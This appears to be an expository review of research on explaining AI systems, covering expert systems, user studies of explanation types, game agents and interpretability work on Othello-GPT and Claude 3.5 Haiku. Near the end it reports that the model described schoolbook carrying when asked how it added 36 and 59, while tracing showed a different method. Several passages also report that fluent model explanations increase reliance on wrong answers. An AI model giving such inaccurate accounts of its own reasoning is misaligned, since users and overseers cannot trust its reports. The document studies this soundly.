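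The record had gaps, however. In one example, the new advisor multiplies the dose by a constant of 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20, because the patient's calcium is high. XPLAIN's developer supplied numerical weights when the program needed them, so it could justify reducing the dose but presumably not reducing it by a fifth. Swartout had also rebuilt only the major parts of the advisor. He supports his claim that the new explanations are better by printing them alongside the old ones. The comparison is convincing, but he did not test whether physicians made better decisions with the new explanations.

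### Do reasons inform people or persuade them?

Builders of expert systems wanted their programs to explain advice so that people would accept it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a survey of 200 physicians that found good explanations to be the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. This finding reflects what physicians said they wanted and doesn't show how explanations affected them.

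In a laboratory study, *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three types of explanation: traces, justifications and accounts of strategy. A trace is roughly what MYCIN's WHY displayed, while the other two resemble Clancey's support and strategic knowledge. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

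The participants were professionals judging work in their own field, so the result is more valuable than a survey of opinions. But there were only 20 auditors, and Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief, not whether the auditors became better at telling good advice from bad. A plausible reason for a wrong conclusion might have been just as persuasive. Ye and Johnson expect the findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are difficult to check. People in those fields would also find it hardest to notice that a convincing justification had misled them.

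*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that justifications broadly improved people's opinions of a system, even of its ease of use, which the justifications did not affect. People who like a system because it gives reasons may therefore overrate its other qualities, possibly including its accuracy. The same research suggests that having to press even a single key may discourage people from looking at an explanation.

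### Reasons that come after the rule

The MYCIN team had thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, Clancey had changed his mind and preferred to call it a "design rationale", an account of why people built the model as they did, which they can use to improve it. He argued that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a good rationalisation does not prove that the rule is true.

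His earlier work contained evidence for this. Low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and medical students had long remembered this by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful and the story still helps students remember it. In many cases, the physicians who had struggled to justify their own rules were also looking for reasons after they had adopted the rules.

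This criticism applies only partly to XPLAIN, because the reasons it gave were the ones it had used to write the program. But those reasons show only that an instruction follows from the facts and methods someone entered. If one of those facts were wrong, XPLAIN could write a harmful instruction and give a fluent justification for it.

Clancey thought a design rationale should record what was wrong with the previous version when people used it. For the digitalis program, it might note that myxedema used to count as a sensitivity and explain why Swartout changed this. Clancey also wished that, instead of building GUIDON first, he had given students MYCIN itself and challenged them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it couldn't handle, then explain why it failed. This would have taught them where the rules stop working, which a list of justifications may not reveal.

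### When the reason for a rule isn't enough

A physician who knows the justification for the tetracycline rule also knows why the rule matters. Damage to the teeth is the reason for the ban, and the physician has to weigh it against the infection. Knowing the justification for Quarto's hand-over rule doesn't help a player in this way, because that rule defines the game. The tetracycline rule is advice, like a warning not to hand over a tall piece, and the reason for a piece of advice is usually the harm it prevents. A Quarto player who memorised the warning without the reason might go on refusing to hand over tall pieces after someone had blocked the row.

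The expert systems are good evidence that people need reasons to recognise exceptions, but that evidence comes from worked examples and designers' experience. None of these researchers compared physicians given only a rule with physicians also given its reason to see which group better judged when to break it.

Even with advice, someone who knows the reason may not know how much is at stake. The certainty numbers in MYCIN's rules combined judgements of how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism and how important it was to consider that organism when choosing a treatment. The steroids rule gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4. Knowing how steroids weaken the immune system would help a physician understand why the rule includes *E. coli*, but not whether the number is 0.4 because *E. coli* is fairly likely or because missing it would be dangerous.

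Swartout describes a similar limit in XPLAIN. Suppose that at 11 at night the program recommends waiting three hours and then giving 0.25 milligrams of digitalis. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at two in the morning. But digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and a sensible physician would probably give the dose earlier. XPLAIN could justify its advice but couldn't indicate how much the timing mattered. Swartout considered programming it to avoid sleeping hours, but feared the program would end up containing more about hospital procedure than about digitalis. He thought it would be better for the program to indicate how important each recommendation was.

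## Which explanations help people predict or use an AI system?

Explanations of newer AI systems have gaps, as XPLAIN's did, and the gaps depend on the type of explanation. A refused loan is a useful case for comparing these types, because the applicant wants to use the explanation to change the application or contest the decision.

### One refused loan, explained six ways

Suppose Mara asks a bank for €18,000 over 36 months. She earns €2,400 a month and has a credit score of 640. The bank's system adds two points for every €100 of monthly income, one point for every ten points of credit score and half a point for every month of the term, then subtracts three points for every €1,000 of the loan. Her total is

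48 + 64 + 18 − 54 = 76.

The system requires 85 points to approve a loan, so it rejects hers. Real systems use more inputs and more complicated calculations, but software can produce the same types of explanation for them.

One common type of explanation gives each input a weight for how much it raised or lowered the result, often compared with a typical applicant. If the typical applicant earns €3,200, has a credit score of 660 and wants €15,000 over 36 months, they score 103. Mara scores 27 points less, of which 16 are due to her income, nine to the size of the loan, two to her credit score and none to the term. A saliency map does much the same for an image by colouring the parts that affected the result most.

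Extending the term to 54 months would add nine points and get Mara the loan. From these weights, though, she would probably conclude that her income is the problem and the term is irrelevant. The term has a weight of zero only because her term is the same as the typical applicant's.

The table compares feature weights with five other types of explanation. Reward breakdowns come from research on systems that choose actions by estimating future rewards. Here, the breakdown divides the bank's expected gain or loss from lending to Mara into parts. The payments are based on 8% interest.

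| Type of explanation | What Mara learns | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Income −16, loan −9, credit score −2, term 0 | Tell which change would get her the loan |
| Rule trace | 48 + 64 + 18 − 54 = 76, which is below 85 | Work out the score of a different application, unless she also knows the rates |
| Contrastive explanation | A colleague with the same credit score got the same loan because he earns €500 more | Find a way that doesn't require a higher income |
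| Counterfactual explanation | With an income of €2,850 she would have got the loan | Use this, if she can't earn €450 more |
| Reward breakdown | The bank expects €2,300 in interest, €2,700 in losses from default and €100 in costs | See what she could change |
| Consequences and available actions | She can borrow €15,000 over 36 months for €470 a month, or €18,000 over 54 months for €398 | Check whether the bank has her details right |

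Mara could reach 85 points by earning €450 more a month, raising her credit score by 90 points, borrowing €3,000 less or taking 18 months longer to repay. Each is a correct counterfactual explanation, though she may not be able to act on all of them. The last row of the table comes closest to explaining why the features matter to her, but she still has a choice to make. The longer term would cut her monthly payments from €564 to €398 but add about €1,190 in interest.

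But a list of options can leave mistakes hidden. Suppose someone at the bank typed in the wrong income and Mara really earns €2,900. Her total should be 86, enough for the loan she asked for. If she sees only the options, she may accept a smaller loan and never discover the mistake. She would be much more likely to notice it in a trace that showed her income. People need to know something about how a system reached its decision to notice when it has gone wrong, even if that knowledge doesn't help them decide what to do next.

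Most of these explanations are local, meaning they concern one decision. A global explanation, such as the full list of rates for Mara's points, covers how the system works in general. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reviews four decades of research and finds little that compares the benefits of the two. It does mention a 2020 study by Lamia Alam, one of Mueller's colleagues, in which local explanations made people more satisfied with individual decisions, while global ones affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system. Mueller and colleagues also complain that developers often build software around an untested idea of what makes a good explanation and never check whether it helps anyone.

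### Teaching people how a system decides

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared explanations that answered four questions: why a system did something, why it didn't do something else, how to get a certain result, and what the system would do if the inputs were different. More than 200 people saw examples of a system at work and then took a test of how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust. People who received why-not explanations understood less but still performed adequately.

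In this experiment, "why" referred to the causes of an output, so the explanations and the test were both about Architecture. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn a simple mechanism from its individual decisions, but the participants didn't have to use those decisions.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, investigated how much of the mechanism to explain. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthfully it describes the system) from its completeness (how much of the system it covers). Seventeen people used a music recommender with explanations that varied in both. The people with the soundest and most complete explanations earned three of the four highest scores for understanding, and most of those with the moderate version were among the lowest. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people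 and a moderate amount to work best. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. With only about four people in each group, though, one or two quick learners could have produced much of this pattern.

Yim Register and Amy Ko (2020), in *Learning Machine Learning with Personal Data Helps Stakeholders Ground Advocacy Arguments in Model Mechanics*, came closer to varying the learner's reason for caring how a model works. They taught people the basics of a simple predictive model using either a set of facts, an invented person's data, or the learner's own data. The learners then wrote letters objecting to badly performing systems that might affect them. Those who had worked with their own data based their arguments more firmly on how the models worked.

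This result is useful to someone in Mara's position, because a complaint about a wrong decision is stronger if it identifies what went wrong. It is also a rare case in which researchers kept the mechanism the same and changed its connection to the learner. But personal data might have helped just by holding people's attention, and writing a persuasive letter is different from choosing a loan well.

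### Watching a machine play

In the studies most similar to the Quarto research, people watch a program play a game and predict what it will do next. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game for this purpose. On each turn, the program had to attack something in one of the four quarters of a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

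The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the program's target and gave a reason, then saw what the program did. One group saw nothing more. Another also got saliency maps, which showed whether properties such as an object's health or size had affected the program's estimates. A third group got bars that divided the program's forecast of its future score into six types of reward, and a fourth got both.

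At the end, all participants described how the program made its decisions. The group that had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that had seen neither (p = .005). The effect of seeing the reward bars was significant (p = .012), but the effect of seeing the saliency maps was not (p = .086). Part of the advantage may have come from the scoring, because participants earned credit for saying that the program tried to maximise its score. The reward bars more or less displayed this, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen them.

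No group showed signs of getting better at prediction over the 14 decisions, and no type of explanation helped throughout. In three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither the most. In one of these, the program attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations had guessed this, while people with both tried to take account of the program's own health and several other things. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together.

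In a harder decision, the program attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. Some people who had seen both explanations got it right by combining the rewards with the attention the program paid to its own health. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the best explanation depends on the situation. This is probably true, but it gives little help to designers who have to choose an explanation before the situation arises.

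An explanation that doesn't improve predictions may still be worth having. Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the program expected penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. This flaw came from the way the program had learned. Anyone deciding whether a program is fit for use needs to know about such a flaw.

Saliency maps have done poorly in other games too. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that maps highlighting the objects that mattered to a Pac-Man program helped people predict its moves no better than ordinary screenshots did. A map that highlights a ghost, for example, doesn't show whether the program is avoiding the ghost or ignoring it because it is too far away to matter. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that the explanations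 researchers draw from saliency maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by changing the game.

Rule traces avoid this vagueness but can be just as hard to use. In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) recorded 319 moves by a program playing noughts and crosses and found 21 small checks that accounted for its choices. For one winning move, the trace shows that the player already holds two squares of a column and that the third is empty. It leaves out the fact that the move wins, which is obvious to anyone who knows the game but is what a beginner needs to be told. For Connect Four, they found 379 checks, and the traces were too long to understand.

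### Adding the goal

Explanations that connected a program's actions to its goal did better. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. They drew a graph of what affects what in the game. For example, building supply depots leads to a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. They then estimated the size of each effect from the program's own training games.

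When someone asks why the program built supply depots and not barracks, the software compares the paths from each action to the reward to find where they differ. It leaves out the middle of the path to keep the answer short. It answers that the program built supply depots to have more of them, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The 120 online participants, 30 in each of four groups, watched five clips of the program playing. Three groups could also ask why it had taken an action or why it hadn't taken another. Everyone then watched eight more clips and was asked to predict the next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score eight out of 16.

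| Explanations received | Average score, of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which quantity an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal, brief | 10.90 |

The brief causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = .006) or explanations of what an action is likely to increase (p = .034). Predictions with the more detailed version were not significantly better or worse than in any other condition.

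The comparison between the second and fourth rows is the most relevant to the distinction between knowing what and knowing why. Both groups learned what an action does, but only the group in the fourth row also learned which of the program's goals it served. The brief causal explanations also compared the action with an alternative and showed a longer chain of causes, so the goal can't explain all of their advantage. The goal was also the program's, not the viewer's. Viewers who learned what supply depots are good for could perhaps have used this in their own games, but Madumal and colleagues tested only predictions. Later research has continued to test predictions. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants choose which of eight plans a program will follow when its enemy starts building heavy units.

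The people who made the best predictions didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher than the others did, so a questionnaire about understanding wouldn't have shown the benefit. They didn't trust the program significantly more either. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the program before they trust it, or that it "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

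### What expert commentators explain

Shoutcasters comment on StarCraft tournaments and explain the game for a living. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, collected 1,024 explanations from ten professional games and sorted them by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
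| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should someone play? | 233 |
| Was that a good move? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

In earlier research by Lim and Dey, about 19% of participants wanted to know why a system did something, but only about 3% of the shoutcasters' explanations dealt with why a player did something. Penney and colleagues attribute this to time pressure. To explain a player's reasons, a commentator has to connect an earlier event with a plan for later while the game continues.

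But explanations in the other categories often served the same purpose. One shoutcaster said that when four enemy units are across the map, "you need to produce more zerglings", which are cheap fighters, and that this means fewer workers. The researchers classified this as advice on how to play, but point out that it also explains why the player isn't making more workers.

Much of this commentary is about Relevance as the Quarto studies define it, because what could happen, how to play and whether a move was good all matter to a player. The counts can't be compared directly with the Quarto ones, because the advice category also included explanations of rules. Still, commentators who can assume their audience knows the rules seem to spend much of their time on what the current position means, whereas people who explained Quarto to beginners talked mostly about Architecture.

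The players in these games were human. Shoutcasters and a professional player had difficulty understanding and judging some of the unusual behaviour of AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had beaten professionals, when they analysed its games. They knew the game extremely well, so their difficulty did not come from ignorance of the rules.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

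AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the program for ideas that people don't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters already knew every rule of chess, so anything they learned about the game from AlphaZero had to be something other than the rules.

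AlphaZero combines a neural network, which turns each position into a long list of numbers, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues chose positions in which the search clearly preferred one continuation to another. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the inferior one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t.

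Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's numbers after t steps of the preferred and the inferior continuation, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, so v depends on only a few of the numbers. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers call each v a concept, and other positions where the same inequalities hold serve as examples of it.

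The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because the patterns in AlphaZero's games could not account for them better than the patterns in human games.

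Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, which nobody named or described to them. They first tried to solve about four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
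| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. In one puzzle that a grandmaster failed at first, White needs to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that the pawn has moved one square, which leaves Black's king less safe.

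A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White is better with the pawn on its new square, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster knew how the pawn moves, as every chess player does, but missed why its position mattered, just as a Quarto beginner can hand over a tall piece without seeing why it matters.

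Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that did both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players at this level, who look for surprising ideas all the time, but they can't rule it out.

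The paper's standard error of 0.12 for the grandmasters' average gain also looks too small. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, improving on eight of the 13 concepts, staying level on three and doing worse on two. Scores change by whole puzzles, so this pattern can't give a standard error across concepts below about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement but much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

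If the gain is real, the grandmasters learned from examples and supplied the reasons themselves. One of them explained a queen move by saying that it stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared for a later advance. Beginners couldn't have done this, so the result doesn't support showing everyone good moves without explanations. Even the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words, and they admit it isn't clear exactly what the example positions have in common.

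### When explanations make wrong answers convincing

AlphaZero's moves were nearly always worth imitating, but most AI systems make mistakes that their users need to catch, and explanations can make this harder. Ye and Johnson had found that justifications made auditors more willing to accept an expert system's conclusions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with its help, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

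Language models raise the same problem, because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model's responses. Explanations made people rely more on the responses, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong responses when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give people something to check, which a fluent explanation may not.

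An explanation's length can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

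Mueller and colleagues connect this danger with the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand complicated things better than they do. More explanation may strengthen this illusion without adding understanding. Justifying why an algorithm works the way it does, without explaining how it works, may be especially risky. Penney and colleagues describe a study by Cotter and others in which such justifications increased people's blind faith in the algorithm, but not the kind of trust that comes from weighing costs and benefits.

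This is a warning against giving Mara only a list of options, or only the bank's reasons for its policy. But few studies have tested the choice directly. Researchers have usually compared one account of a system's workings with another, or with none, and then asked people to describe the system, predict it or decide whether to accept its advice. The evidence on whether people act better when they also know why a system's features matter to them is therefore mostly indirect. A loan like Mara's would suit a direct test. Some applicants would see the scoring rule, some their options and some both, and the bank would need to have the wrong income on file for a few of them.

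## Can interpretability research say why a part of a neural network matters?

A bank could show Mara its scoring rule because somebody at the bank wrote it, but nobody writes the rules of a large neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the next, until the outputs improve. The result is a file of billions or even trillions of numbers. Engineers can open the file and read any of them, but they won't find a rule written there. Quarto's Architecture fits on a page of instructions, while finding out what a network's parts are and how they work together is a research field of its own. Researchers can now often show that an output depends on a particular part. This doesn't explain why the part matters, because a part can be important to a network's calculations but unimportant to the people who use the results.

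### Does the network use the information it contains?

A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain a piece of information, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict that information from them. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a person's handwriting can reveal that they are left-handed, even though they don't use that fact to decide what to write.

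To test for use, researchers intervene. They replace some of the activations, let the network finish its calculation and see what changes. The effect of a feature, meaning a pattern in the activations that stands for something, is the difference the replacement makes:

effect = y(x) − y(x with f replaced by f′).

Here x is the input, f is the feature's activation, f′ is the value that researchers put in its place, and y is the output they measure. If a network gives a move a probability of 10% before the replacement and 1% after it, the feature's effect on that move's probability is nine percentage points. The effect depends on which f′ and y the researchers choose, so a feature can have a large effect on one output and none on another.

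### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

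The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as A4 and H6. It never received the rules, a picture of the board, or even the information that B4 and C4 are neighbouring squares. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

To test whether the network had memorised the games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table couldn't do this, because it would have no entries for the missing games.

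Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes, which were small neural networks, got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the researchers applied the same method to an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, always got at least 20% wrong, so the researchers concluded that the network did not record the board in a simple form.

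In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These categories suit Othello-GPT's task better than black and white because it predicts both players' moves in turn. A disc that stays black for ten turns switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. With the new categories, a linear probe classified 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. People see a board in colours, and assuming that the network used the same categories had hidden the simpler description. Even listing a network's parts depends on researchers guessing the right categories.

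*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to playing Othello, hearing a voice call out next moves that are nearly always legal, and then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the exact position in your game. The seeds make it likely that the caller is keeping track of the board. You could make sure by moving one seed and listening for a different call.

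Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on C4, a white one on D4 and E4 empty. Black can play on E4 because this traps the disc on D4. If D4 were black, and Black could capture nothing along any other line, the move would be illegal. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network. They kept the list of moves the same and altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

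The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so the network wasn't just recalling a similar game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer. These experiments provide strong evidence, which the probes alone could not, that the network's predictions depend on its record of the board.

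### What matters to two different Othello networks

Li and colleagues also used their edits to measure how much each square contributed to a predicted move. They changed the network's record of one square at a time and noted how far the probability of the move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

They did the same with a second network, which they had trained on championship games between people. The squares that made a move legal usually mattered there too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues' explanation is that expert moves depend on the whole position. On this reading, the first network learned which moves are allowed, and the second also learned something about which moves are good, much like Hintikka's distinction between definitory and strategic rules.

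The evidence for the strategic part is weaker. The second network learned from fewer than 150,000 games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal, so some of the extra squares may reflect confusion rather than strategy. Better evidence that networks can represent strategy comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the program Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions.

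Either way, the comparison shows that researchers couldn't tell from a network's design alone which squares matter. The two Othello networks had the same design and the same possible moves, but they learned from different games, so training rewarded different things.

### General rules or many rules of thumb?

Othello-GPT's record of the board doesn't account for everything the network does. If the network worked out the board first and then used it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order is sometimes reversed from about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a shortcut that ignores most of the board may be good enough. But editing the record still changed the predictions late in the game, with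 only 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to run more than one method at once.

Othello-GPT can't work out the board as a person would. A person replays the game from the start and turns over the trapped discs after each move, which takes up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it can't feed the finished board from one move into its calculation for the next. Instead, it seems to combine many small rules that are usually right. For example, if a player has placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. This is sometimes wrong for one of those discs, and later layers then have to correct it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works surprisingly well even on a version with a single layer, which suggests that a network can guess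 much of the board without following the game.

Later papers differ on how much this shows. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that such networks learn the rules and dynamics of the game and do not merely memorise patterns. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the network must have picked up some regularities in the rules. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board but also uses various brittle rules of thumb. The paper says such evidence supports a world model "that only partially explains the system's behavior".

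The last account fits the experiments best. But a long list of local checks may be compatible with a general rule. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also checks one line of the board after another, and a reader who saw only the checks, all happening at once, might not recognise the short program behind them. The experiments don't yet show whether Othello-GPT's checks have a short description.

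The difference matters to anyone who relies on a network, because a network that applied a general rule correctly would be as reliable in strange positions as in familiar ones, while one that uses a collection of rules of thumb may fail when several of them are wrong at once. Testing Othello-GPT on ordinary games would do little to show which it uses, since it makes about one mistake in 10,000 predictions.

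### What turns a feature on, and what the feature does

Othello has 64 squares, so researchers knew what to look for. A large language model has far more features, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore use a second language model to write a short description of each feature, usually based on the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

A description of what turns a feature on leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the idea of war in the model's output. Both facts are needed to explain the feature, which helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

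The researchers compared the usual descriptions with two kinds based on output. The first uses the words that a feature would promote if it acted directly on the model's vocabulary. For the second, they turned the feature up while the model read random text and recorded which words became more or less likely. They tested all three kinds in two ways on more than 12,000 features from four models.

The input test checks whether a description identifies what activates the feature. A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five produce higher activations on average. For the output test, the researchers turn up the feature and let the model continue an opening such as "I think". They do the same with two random features, and another language model has to pick which of the three sets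 of texts matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, while the two kinds based on output did better on the output test. For individual neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions based on activating text passed the input test, compared with 71.2% and 74% of those based on output. For one set of features from Gemma-2 2B, 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating text passed the output test, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% of those based on output. Descriptions that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests.

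The two kinds of description often differ. The researchers compared the two descriptions of each of 100 features that had passed both tests, and judged 41 pairs to be similar. In 23 pairs the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the output description was more general, and in 13 there was no clear connection.

Looking only at inputs can also lead researchers to dismiss a feature. Some features respond to no text in a large sample, so researchers call them dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions to write texts that might activate such features. The texts activated 62% of the dead features in the running total that passes between the model's layers, but only 9% of those in another part of the model.

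Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. The test also turns a feature up to an unusually high level, which shows what the feature can do, and that may differ from what it does in ordinary use. But anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adjusting a feature needs a description of its effects, and a label like "business competition" would mislead them.

Combining the descriptions resembles how Terfloth and colleagues connected rules with strategy in their integrated explanations of Quarto, but here both descriptions are about Architecture. A person can know that a feature responds to business news and promotes talk of war and still not know whether the feature matters.

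### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A feature is one step in a calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how features work together. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, with a more readable stand-in built from features. They could then graph which features influenced which for a single prompt, and test parts of the graph by intervening in the original model.

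One prompt was a request to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other found the last digit, using what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method would also give 95, but the graph shows a different one. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by a method that nobody had described to it.

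Which account is better depends on what a person wants to do. The school method is enough for someone who wants to check the answer on paper, even though the model worked differently, but someone who wants to know what mistakes to expect from the model needs the traced account. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The model could also answer 85 if its estimate came out too low, but a reminder about carrying might not fix that error, because forgetting to carry didn't cause it.

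The schoolbook answer makes the result look reasonable without showing how the model reached it, much like the justifications MYCIN's physicians gave for rules they already followed. This does little harm with a sum, because anyone can check it. An applicant who asks a language model why it recommended refusing a loan can't check the answer as easily, and that answer may be no more faithful than the model's account of addition.

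The graph has its own limits, because it describes a single prompt and a stand-in that only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A part can also have more than one function. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in other settings, such as citations in which the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume.

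### Can a part have a function if nobody designed it?

The dual nature theory treats a machine as both a structure and a thing with a purpose, and it holds that purposes come from people. Nobody at Anthropic designed this feature for anything, so on this theory it isn't *for* adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, even though it seems natural to say that it is. Biologists have the same difficulty with organs. The philosophers Robert Cummins and Ruth Millikan offered different ways of talking about functions without a designer.

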